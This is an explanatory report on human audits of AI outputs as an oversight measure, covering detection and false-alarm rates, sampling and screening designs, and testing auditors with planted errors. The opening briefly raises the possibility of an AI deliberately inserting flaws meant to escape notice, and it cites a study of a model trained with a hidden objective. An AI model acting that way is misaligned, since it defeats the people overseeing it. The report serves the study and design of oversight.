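# Human audits of AI outputs as a safety measure, and what they can and cannot catch

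## What a human audit of AI output is

A human audit is a check in which a person reads an AI system's output for faults and can have it stopped, corrected or investigated. The output might be a medical record summary, a legal brief, a block of code or a reply to a customer. The person is called the auditor, though many studies say "reviewer". Most of the faults an auditor looks for are unintentional, but some could be flaws that the system inserted deliberately, in a form likely to escape notice.

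Audits are a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people watch how an AI system runs and what it produces, and step in when their professional judgment, a set standard or the law calls for it. The paper is partly a response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so even a careful audit is ineffective if it finds a fault but nothing changes as a result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), accordingly includes the authority to stop an agent's actions or roll them back.

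An audit also requires the reviewer to read the output, not just sign it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes how reviewers with more work than they can manage keep approving outputs at the old pace, sometimes in batches with little or no examination. The institution appears to outsiders to be working as before.

### One output, from selection to decision

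In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the system answers yes in its draft. But her record lists a blood thinner, which is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen.

First the draft has to reach an auditor. The clinic might have a nurse read every draft, a random few, or only those selected by screening, an automatic first pass that ranks or flags outputs for people to read. If the draft about ibuprofen isn't selected, the nurse's skill makes no difference to this patient. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, similarly argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent reviewers does not determine which ones do.

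Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring, and all of them apply when the nurse reads the draft. The relevant information must be available, so the medicines list has to be open next to the draft. The nurse must notice the blood thinner on the list. She must also interpret it correctly, which requires knowing that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. If any of these conditions fails, a fluent and friendly reply goes out with the mistake in it.

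The mistake in this draft is an error of commission, meaning that the output contains something wrong. If the draft had recommended rest and a cold compress but left out a warning the patient needed, that would have been an error of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI-drafted legal documents, explains why omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation in a database, but has to redo the research to find a controlling precedent that the draft omits, because nothing in the draft points to it.

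When the nurse notices something, she judges whether it is a fault and how serious it is. She can then release the draft, correct it or escalate it. Correcting it repairs only this reply, while escalating it sends the case to someone with more knowledge or power, such as a pharmacist or the team that runs the system, who may find that the system never consults the medicines list. Releasing the draft is also a decision. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person who watches and chooses not to intervene still certifies the output.

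Baum and Laux also clarify that a check can stop an output only if it comes before the output takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass in between. If the clinic holds all its replies until a nurse reads the day's batch at six o'clock, the audit can still protect the patient with the sore knee. If the replies went out at noon, the same reading at six can lead to an urgent phone call and a better system next week, but it cannot stop the reply.

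### Three practices that resemble an audit

A person who approves an agent's action before it runs also says yes or no, but is judging a proposal, often without seeing what will come of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of such agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. Approvers are also worse placed than auditors for reasons that have little to do with information. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who are trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent and who, after enough requests,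 stop paying close attention to what they approve. An organisation can give an audit to somebody who gains nothing from a yes, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that kind of separation.

Rating outputs to train a model is also a separate activity. Developers have people judge a model's answers and use those judgements to build a reward model, a second AI system that *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes as imitating human judgement. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater's judgement influences the model's future answers in general but does not block the answer being rated, which may never have had a recipient.

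The line between auditing and rating can blur, because an audit leaves a record of approvals and corrections that developers may want to train on. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training then favours the confident, easily skimmed outputs that tired people approve. They offer supporting research but do not demonstrate the loop directly. Their argument is a good reason to check the quality of audit verdicts before training on them.

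The third related practice is examining the model itself to find out what it is disposed to do. Anthropic, for instance, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and graded teams of investigators on whether they uncovered it. An auditor of outputs has the narrower task of judging whether something is wrong with a particular piece of text or code.

### Found, missed and wrongly flagged

Three rates describe how an audit performs. The detection rate, called sensitivity or recall in other fields, is the share of faulty items, or of individual faults, that auditors find. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that auditors wrongly flag. Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty, so it describes the AI system's output rather than the auditors.

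Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are faulty, a prevalence of 2%. Auditors read all of them, find half of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 10 found | 10 missed | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 49 false alarms | 931 correctly passed | 980 |
| All outputs | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, five out of six flags in the table are mistaken, because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones. If the same auditors, with the same skill, reviewed 1,000 outputs of which 200 were faulty, they would produce 100 correct flags and 40 false ones. The chance that a flag is correct therefore depends on how common faults are in the outputs, as well as on the auditors' skill.

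A detection rate on its own can mislead too, since an auditor who flags everything finds every fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a remedy. This is a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell a signal from noise from how ready they are to report one. The usual measure of the ability is

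d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. (The theory's name for this ability is also "sensitivity", an unlucky overlap with the other name for the detection rate.) For the auditors in the table, d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. Now imagine colleagues of theirs who find 80% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flag 21% of the sound ones. They catch 16 faults where the first group caught 10, which looks like a great improvement, and they raise about 206 false alarms. Their d′ is 1.65. They are no better at telling faulty from sound and have only become readier to flag, what Langer and colleagues call a difference in response bias.

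In real use, nobody knows in advance which outputs are faulty, so nobody can fill in the left-hand column of the table. To measure a detection rate, testers need an answer key that records which items are faulty and where. They usually create one by putting known faults, called planted errors, into items, and then see who finds them.

### Three uses and the designs they need

An organisation can use an audit to stop a bad output, estimate how common bad outputs are, or learn what kinds occur. The example of the 1,000 outputs suggests that one audit doesn't do all three at once, though people often speak as if it did.

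The audit in the table is a worthwhile but incomplete way to stop bad outputs. It stops ten faulty outputs and lets ten through, which lowers the share of faults in what is released from 2% to 1.1%. It also holds up 49 sound outputs for a second look. An audit for this purpose has to take place before release, and the auditor needs the authority to hold an output back. If there is no time to read everything, it makes sense to start with the outputs most likely to be faulty, because a fault in an unread output goes straight through. Where a missed fault would do great harm, an organisation may reasonably tell its auditors to flag outputs on slight suspicion and accept the false alarms.

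Auditors can estimate how common faults are after release, but a simple estimate requires a random sample, because outputs picked for looking suspicious will contain more faults than the rest. The auditors' own errors also distort the estimate. In the table, they flagged 5.9% of the outputs, nearly three times the true prevalence. If a senior colleague rechecked the flags and removed the false alarms, the remaining figure would be 1%, half the true prevalence. Working out how far off either figure is requires measuring the auditors' detection rate and false-alarm rate.

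Sample size is the other difficulty. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that find studies and extract their results for a continually updated meta-analysis. The paper reports a human check of the agents' work on a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, and calls this "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study". That caution is justified, because if 2% of items are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty items 55% of the time. Auditors can also miss faulty items that are in the sample.

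An audit meant to learn what kinds of fault occur depends less on counting and more on curiosity. The faults that auditors find may be a poor guide to the ones they miss, which could all be of a kind that nobody thought to look for. This kind of audit therefore benefits from varied material, auditors who can follow a hunch, and notes in their own words instead of checkboxes.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed an audit close to this type for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week and point out undesired behaviour. The researchers later added a filter for choosing which conversations to focus on and a feature for sharing with other tutors, and the tutors valued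 both. Such a filter is useful for finding interesting failures, but it would bias an estimate of how often the assistant fails, because the tutors no longer read a representative sample. Even with the new features, the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, which was prudent but meant that the tutors couldn't see its effect.

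Some designs deliberately combine these purposes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of research done by AI systems, mainly to catch a loss of human understanding of that research. Auditors could choose items at their own discretion, by automated signs of risk, at random, or by a combination of these. If a quarter of the items would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. At the 2% prevalence used in the table, that chance falls to 29%, even if auditors recognise every failure they see. When failures are rarer, the paper proposes choosing items by signs of risk.

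### Where the practice comes from

Reading other people's work for faults is much older than AI. Michael Fagan published his method of formal software inspection in 1976, and *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) traces its development into today's quick, tool-supported code review. It also cites Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 finding that code review shares knowledge and improves code as well as catching defects, so a team that reviews all its code may still be poor at catching them. Radiologists use double reading, in which two doctors interpret the same image, often without knowing each other's verdict. Experiments on AI output came later, including OpenAI's tests in 2022 and 2024 of whether AI-written critiques help people find faults. A small early pilot of human auditing adds little evidence. Its authors thought it a weak test, mainly because the auditors had too little time.

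The studies from 2025 and 2026 were closer to ordinary work. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that guide AI coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI system had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed.

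## Choosing which outputs people read

Most organisations that use AI for routine work get far more output than their staff can read, so they have to choose which outputs to read. Auditors can read everything, read a random sample, read the outputs that screening ranks worst, or split their time between the worst-ranked outputs and a random sample of the rest. The best choice depends mainly on how rare the faults are.

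### The chance of catching at least one fault

Suppose that k outputs are faulty, that auditors read a random fraction f of all outputs, and that their detection rate is d. They catch a particular faulty output only if they read it and also notice the fault, which has a probability of fd. It gets past them with probability 1 − fd, and all k get past them with probability (1 − fd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

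1 − (1 − fd)^k

Catching one faulty output can be enough to start an investigation, but an organisation that mainly wants to stop bad outputs should look instead at the average number caught, which is kfd. The formula also assumes that the auditors' misses are independent of each other. If all the faulty outputs share a fault that the auditors don't recognise, the auditors will miss every one, however many outputs they read.

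Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a week and its auditors have time to read 500 of them. The auditors notice half of the faulty outputs they read, a higher share than the physicians in Biro's study noticed.

### Reading everything

If ten of each week's 100,000 outputs are faulty, reviewers who read them all would catch at least one faulty output in 99.9% of weeks. But they would need 200 times the available hours, and on average they would still miss five of the ten.

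For decades, financial auditors have had to choose which records to examine. The main American standard on sampling is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion would do. If that comparison doesn't justify accepting any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything, but the standard treats such cases as rare.

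The standard also distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the rest, from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor looks at a misstatement and fails to recognise it. Reading everything removes sampling risk but does not reduce nonsampling risk, which can be large. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS nearly doubles its estimate for individuals, from $145 billion to $278 billion, to allow for what its examiners missed. The adjustment is a statistical estimate, and the IRS had not analysed why the examiners missed so much. If the adjustment is roughly right, trained examiners found only about half the unreported tax in the returns they audited.

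Reading every output is still the right choice when there are few, or for a small class of outputs where any fault left unread could be disastrous.

### Reading a random sample

With 500 random reads and ten faulty outputs a week, f is 0.005 and the weekly chance of catching at least one faulty output is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^10, or about 2.5%. Over a full year that chance rises to 73%, but the system would have produced 520 faulty outputs in that time.

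Auditors are more likely to catch common faults. If 2% of all outputs have some fault, 2,000 outputs a week are faulty, and auditors would catch at least one about 99% of the time with the same 500 reads. On average they would read ten faulty outputs and notice the fault in five, so they would probably recognise a pattern by the end of the week.

Another advantage of random reading is that nobody needs to guess in advance what a fault will look like. But when faults are very rare, even a random sample can contain too few to estimate how common they are. Meta has people label samples of what users see on Facebook and Instagram, and for some kinds of violation they find too few examples to estimate a rate, so the company publishes only an upper limit.

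### Reading what screening ranks worst

Suppose screening flags 400 outputs, including six of the ten faulty ones. The auditors read all 400, so f is 1 for those six, and the chance of catching at least one rises to 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. The screening doesn't have to be precise to achieve this, since 394 of the flagged outputs are sound. It doesn't have to be thorough either, because with just one faulty output among the 400, the auditors would have a 50% chance of catching a fault, twenty times the chance with random reading.

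Screening can leave all the faulty outputs out of the 400 because it often relies on signs of uncertainty, and some wrong answers show none. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of AI answers to financial questions, tested several ways of choosing 20% of answers for review. Methods based on visible uncertainty caught between 7% and 25% of the confident wrong answers. Random selection would have caught about 20%, more than some of these methods did. Two methods based on the model's internal state caught 26% to 40%, which still left most of the confident errors unread.

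Even when screening finds the right outputs, their order matters if time runs out. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers shouldn't simply start with the answer most likely to be wrong. They propose ranking answers by

risk × ease of intervention × impact ÷ cost of review

One study compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers built from public financial and scientific data, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers selected by each ranking were wrong. But only about 43 of those selected by risk could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules decided which answers counted as correctable.

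Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking left unread every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, and the wrong answers it left unread were more severe overall. Park and colleagues give credit only for repairing an answer, not for withholding or escalating it. An auditor with the authority to stop an output doesn't need to know how to fix it, so severity should probably count for more in a safety audit than ease of repair.

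### Splitting the time

A mixed approach might have people read 400 flagged outputs and 100 chosen at random from the other 99,600. The table compares the chance of at least one catch in a week, again assuming a detection rate of 50%.

| Faulty outputs that week | 500 random reads | 500 worst-ranked | 400 flagged, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with 6 ranked among the worst | 2.5% | 98% | 98% |
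| 10, with none ranked among the worst | 2.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2,000, with none ranked among the worst | 99% | 0% | 63% |

Random samples suit common faults and screening suits rare ones. In a mixture, a small random share can also expose faults that the screening misses, but the last two rows show that it does so reliably only when those faults are fairly common. If screening misses a fault in 2% of outputs, 100 random reads a week have a 98% chance of exposing it within four weeks. If it misses a fault in ten outputs out of 100,000, the chance is only 23% after a year.

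Lawyers use the same check, which they call an elusion test, when software or keyword searches select which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. As the law firm Hunton explains, people review a random sample of the documents that the search left out, and the share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. Courts sometimes require the test. In a ruling published by FindLaw, the company Deal Genius had to test whether the documents its search terms left out included relevant ones.

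The best evidence on the trade-offs of mixing random and targeted selection comes from the IRS, which runs about 15,000 random audits a year for research, alongside audits of returns that look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the results of past random audits to compare ways of choosing 600 returns a year between 2006 and 2014. Choosing at random would have recovered $12.7 million. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment would have recovered $43.6 million, but a model's estimate of the average underpayment among all taxpayers would have been off by about 16%.

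Giving a tenth of the audits to a random sample reduced that error to about 6%, and the recovered sum was still $41.3 million. But estimates based only on the random audits typically missed the true figure by more than a third, because there were so few of them.

The IRS also uses data from random audits to train one of the scores that pick out suspicious returns. An organisation could use random audits of AI outputs in the same way. If it trained its screening only on faults that earlier screening had flagged, the new version would have little chance to learn about the faults that earlier screening had missed.

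### Estimating a rate from a mixed sample

Auditors can also use a mixture to estimate how common faults are, as long as every output had some known chance of selection. They have to weight each output they read by the number it represents. In the example, a flagged output represents only itself, while each of the 100 random reads represents 996 unflagged outputs.

Suppose the auditors find 40 faulty outputs among the flagged ones and one in the random sample. That is 41 out of 500, or 8.2%, which is too high because suspicious outputs are overrepresented among those read. With the correct weights, the one fault in the random sample counts as 996, so the estimated total is 40 + 996 = 1,036, or about 1% of the week's output, not counting faults the auditors overlooked. Nearly all of that estimate comes from a single fault, and a second in the random sample would have almost doubled it, so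 an organisation should combine several weeks of results before trusting the number.

Online platforms use more refined versions of this method. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes one for videos that break YouTube's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's version, which gives each item a chance of selection that rises with its views and its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that every item can be selected, then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The system has run daily for over a year. An AI model does most of the labelling and people check its quality, so Pinterest's experience supports the sampling design but provides little evidence about human auditors.

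### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Screening sorts outputs by how likely they are to be faulty. An organisation can also sort them by how much harm a fault would do, which it can often tell from the type of output. A reply about changing a drug dose matters more than one about parking, whether or not either looks suspicious. The organisation can divide outputs into groups and sample each group at its own rate, which is called stratified sampling.

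Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as a single entry large enough to distort the accounts. They may then divide the remaining items into groups of similar ones and sample from each group. Every item in those groups must have a chance of being selected.

For AI outputs, whether a mistake can be undone deserves as much attention as its size. A clinic can correct a wrong appointment time the next day, but it can't take back a dose that a patient has already swallowed. Auditors also need to see irreversible outputs before release, while they can sample the reversible ones afterwards. Here is one way to divide the 500 reads, with invented numbers for each group:

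| Type of output | Number per week | Reads | Chance of catching a given faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and hard to undo | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Serious but reversible | 4,800 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Minor | 95,000 | 100 | 0.05% |

Anyone who adopts this plan accepts that almost all minor faults will get through. The 100 reads in the bottom row are still worthwhile, partly because somebody has to check that the outputs there really are minor. A message the system filed under "administration" may contain medical advice.

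The accounting standard also warns that auditors can't find missing entries by sampling the entries that exist. They have to sample from a source that would include the missing ones, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. Similarly, if the clinic's system wrongly decides that an urgent message needs no reply, the nurse has no draft to read. The clinic would have to sample patients' incoming messages to discover the problem.

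### A simulation of food-assistance payments

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has long used random audits. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023), state agencies draw a random sample of households each month, totaling about 50,000 cases a year nationwide, then interview the participants and examine their circumstances in detail. USDA staff review about half of those cases again.

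A random sample can still give biased results if reviewers treat some cases differently after the draw. The US Department of Agriculture found problems with the quality of the data in 2014 and suspended its reporting of error rates for two fiscal years while it examined the systems in all 50 states (USDA, 2018). A memo from the department's Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) lists extra scrutiny of cases with errors, after the random draw, as an example of bias. If staff recheck only the cases where they found an error, they can remove errors from the count but won't find the ones they missed in other cases.

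These audits measure errors after payment, but a 2025 law gives states a strong reason to prevent them. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if its payment error rate, the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, is 6% or more. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used records from the 2024 audits to simulate having experienced staff check selected cases before payment. In those records, 27 of the 49 jurisdictions he studied (48 states and the District of Columbia) had error rates of 6% or more.

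When reviewers checked only what AI had flagged, 19 of the 27 got below the target. When reviewers also made ordinary checks of cases without flags, 26 did. When they made only ordinary checks, without any AI flags, and started with the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest, 25 did.

This was a simulation, so no AI system read any case files and no reviewers took part. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could detect only errors that leave a trace in the file, such as a wage copied wrongly from a payslip, and not income that the household never mentioned. He assumed it would flag 80% of the detectable errors and that 80% of its flags would be right. Reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. In an ordinary check, they would spend ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there.

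The result for AI flags alone depends heavily on the first of these assumptions, the range of errors the AI can notice. Only 14 jurisdictions reached the target when that range was narrower, while all 27 did when it included unreported income. Making the AI more reliable within its original range helped much less, since even perfect flagging of those errors raised the number only to 21. The result varied less when ordinary review was added, with 25 to 27 jurisdictions reaching the target across the same changes in range.

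Ordinary review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. This comparison is less reliable, because Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag would be quicker and more successful than an ordinary check. When he raised the success rate of ordinary checks to 80%, the ratio fell to 2.8. The counts are also somewhat optimistic, because the public records understate official error rates and he used hindsight to choose the best scope of review for each budget.

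The combination brought every jurisdiction below 6% except the District of Columbia. This was partly because, in the simulation, reviewers who had dealt with the flags in a case didn't look at the rest of it. In another version, they also checked the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

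## Testing auditors with planted errors

The sampling calculations assumed that auditors notice half of the faults they read. An organisation can instead measure the rate for its own auditors by testing them with planted errors. Most of the work and most of the mistakes in running such a test occur before the auditors start reading.

### Specifying the errors

A detection rate applies only to the kind of error tested. A nurse who reliably spots a wrong dose may overlook a missing warning. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore start by specifying an error that the organisation must detect. They point out that the number of people assigned to checking doesn't show that they can do it.

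The errors to plant can come from past incidents, auditors' notes or a professional standard. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with trainee doctors, used papers that broke published guidelines for reporting medical research. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, drew up 62 categories of error before planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy to distinguish good AI reviewers from bad ones. Creating harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A test for human auditors needs omissions too, because auditors have to notice missing information as well as wrong statements.

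Grading each type of error by severity helps, because an average detection rate can hide that auditors catch only the blatant cases. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted four types of error in research papers, each at three levels of severity. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. The levels are comparable only within a type, so a "subtle" arithmetic error may be easier to find than a "subtle" citation error.

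Graders also need written definitions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which built a benchmark of clinical notes with known errors, first had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without written definitions. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although the models and the set of details had also changed. The rubric's first question was whether a competent doctor might act differently if the error went uncorrected.

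### Building the answer key

Documents written by experts may contain too many errors to serve as an answer key for testing auditors. The researchers who built the benchmark checked 98 notes, written by clinicians for two public collections of mock consultations, against the consultation transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that could matter to the patient's care. The notes averaged about 11 such discrepancies in one collection and 7 in the other, most often a missing fact. If these notes had been the answer key, an auditor who correctly pointed out a missing allergy could have lost a mark for it.

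The 100% figure depends on a strict standard that a single AI model applied, and the notes in one collection are deliberately terse. Even so, the discrepancies are frequent enough to give good reason to check an answer key against the source before borrowing it.

The researchers built their key from the transcripts instead. An AI model listed the facts that a complete note must contain, with a supporting quotation for each, without seeing any note. Three further AI checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. If serious problems remained after one revision, the researchers normally discarded the list. In one collection of recordings, they discarded 19 of 57 lists, partly because the model had confidently stated facts based on garbled speech. After they corrected the instructions and inputs and allowed themselves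 to delete some disputed items, they discarded four.

The researchers also tested the method on consultations that already had human-written lists of facts. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, but its lists were nearly twice as long as the human ones, so the researchers had to separate the essential facts from the rest. They then repaired the clinicians' notes to match, making between 15 and 19 edits per note on average. After these edits, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

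Planting an omission was just as hard. The researchers tried 126 times to remove a fact from a note completely, and 55 attempts (44%) failed verification. In 29 cases a trace of the fact survived elsewhere in the note, for instance in a conclusion that still relied on a deleted examination finding. In 28 cases the note no longer read naturally, and some attempts also removed other facts. An attempt could fail for more than one reason. Some of the difficulty arose because some targets combined several facts, which choosing targets more carefully would have avoided. But about a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place, so repetition is also an obstacle.

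The researchers discarded the failures instead of fixing them. This kept the answer key accurate but biased the set toward facts that a note mentions only once, so they also built notes that kept part of the fact or a second mention of it.

An organisation testing its own staff can work on a much smaller scale. Someone other than the person who planted each error should check the item against the source to confirm that the error is there, that nothing else has changed, and that the text reads naturally.

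### One error per item or several

Planting several errors in each item gives more data per hour of an auditor's time. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a medical journal's test of its own reviewers, who received three published trials with nine major errors added to each. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the papers also contained five minor errors and that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

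When an item contains many planted errors, flagging it is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill. A reviewer with a 30% chance of noticing each of nine errors has a 96% chance of noticing at least one. A reviewer who finds two errors may also grow suspicious and read the rest differently.

Planting one error per item avoids both problems and looks more like ordinary output. In the clinical benchmark, each altered note contained exactly one change, though removing a fact from three sections counted as one. Zubeldia and colleagues compromised by spreading the 12 errors for most papers over three copies, four to a copy, to keep the density realistic. One error per item is the better choice for most audits of AI output, unless the items are long and real ones often contain several faults.

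### Mixing in sound items

A test must include sound items to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The best sound item is the unaltered version of a faulty one, shown to a different auditor. For example, half the auditors might see draft A with its fault and draft B without, while the other half see the reverse. Any difference in how often the two groups flag a draft then comes from the fault, not from the draft's topic or style. No auditor should see both versions of a draft, because comparing them would reveal the change.

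Items that testers assume are sound may contain real faults that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, human researchers checked 316 possible faults that an AI tool had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them. Testers therefore have to examine each flag on a supposedly sound item before counting it as a false alarm. Suppose auditors flag 12 of 120 such items, and five of those flags turn out to be right. The false-alarm rate is then 7 out of 115, or about 6%, rather than 10%.

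Testers also have to decide how common the faulty items should be. At a realistic prevalence of 2%, each of 20 auditors would have to read 200 items to see four planted errors. If 40% of the items are faulty, ten per auditor are enough, so nearly every small test raises the prevalence. Testers can still use the measured detection and false-alarm rates to estimate results at 2%, but only if they assume that auditors read just as carefully when faults are rare.

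### Blinding, time and tools

Auditors shouldn't know which items are faulty, or how many, and they shouldn't recognise the originals. The trial with trainee doctors used papers several years old that the trainees were unlikely to have read, and the medical journal removed authors' names from its three papers. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which auditor gave them.

A test should give auditors the same time and tools they have on the job. If the nurse normally has two minutes and the patient's record on screen, a test with ten minutes and no record doesn't measure how well the nurse catches errors at work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much such limits can matter, though it tested an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer checked drafts against companies' financial statements and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups,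 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Auditors who normally work with an automated checker, but would have to carry on without it if it failed, need to be tested both with and without it. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation that has let its staff's practice lapse detects 99.3% of errors while its checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. These figures come from a model, not from observation, but a test with the checker switched on would not reveal such a gap.

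### Instructions and records

Auditors need to know what counts as a fault. In *One note in three*, a companion study to the clinical benchmark, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into draft notes, and used AI models to search for errors and then review the results.

The researchers reviewed a sample of 1,295 possible errors twice with the same AI model and the same evidence, changing only the instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A model from another developer found errors in 54.8% of the notes under the first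 instruction, so the results also depended on the choice of model.

The two instructions define a fault differently, and neither gives the true rate. The difference is most obvious for text under the wrong heading, which is easy to excuse but most people would want to move. The experiment used AI reviewers, so the size of the effect may differ for people, but two groups of human auditors with different instructions could easily produce results that can't be compared. Testers should write the instruction down, give every auditor the same one, and publish it with the result.

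Fox and colleagues also asked two clinicians to judge a mixture of confirmed errors and possible errors that the strict review had rejected. One clinician called 29 of 30 items genuine errors, and the other called all 16 of theirs genuine. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, this can't show whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. The rejected items had looked important to the AI reviewers, so they were poor substitutes for items already known to be sound, which would have made the result easier to interpret.

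Before learning any answers, auditors should record a verdict on each item, the location of any fault, why it is a fault, and what they would do about it. Their confidence and the time they took are also easy to record, and can help testers explain the results later.

### Flagging, locating and repairing

An auditor can succeed at three levels: flagging the faulty item, locating the fault, and proposing a correct repair. In the draft that tells a patient on a blood thinner that she can use ibuprofen, a nurse who objects only to the casual tone has flagged the item but not located the fault. A nurse who objects to the ibuprofen but suggests naproxen, which carries a similar bleeding risk, has located the fault but not repaired it. A nurse who flags the ibuprofen, removes the advice and refers the question to a pharmacist has succeeded at all three levels.

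Suppose auditors read 20 drafts with one planted error each and 20 sound drafts. They flag four of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Their results on the faulty drafts might look like this:

| What counts as success | Faulty drafts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging the draft | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Locating the planted fault | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Proposing a correct repair | 6 of 20 | 30% |

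Auditors overlooked the planted fault in ten drafts but flagged two of those ten for some other reason, which accounts for the difference between the first row and the second. A false-alarm rate of 20% would produce about two such flags in ten drafts.

Which row matters depends on what happens after the audit. If a flag holds the draft until a second person has examined it thoroughly, the first row is a fair measure of protection, even though it includes lucky flags. If the second person looks only at the passage the auditor marked, the auditor has to locate the fault. If the auditor's correction goes straight to the patient, only the last row matters.

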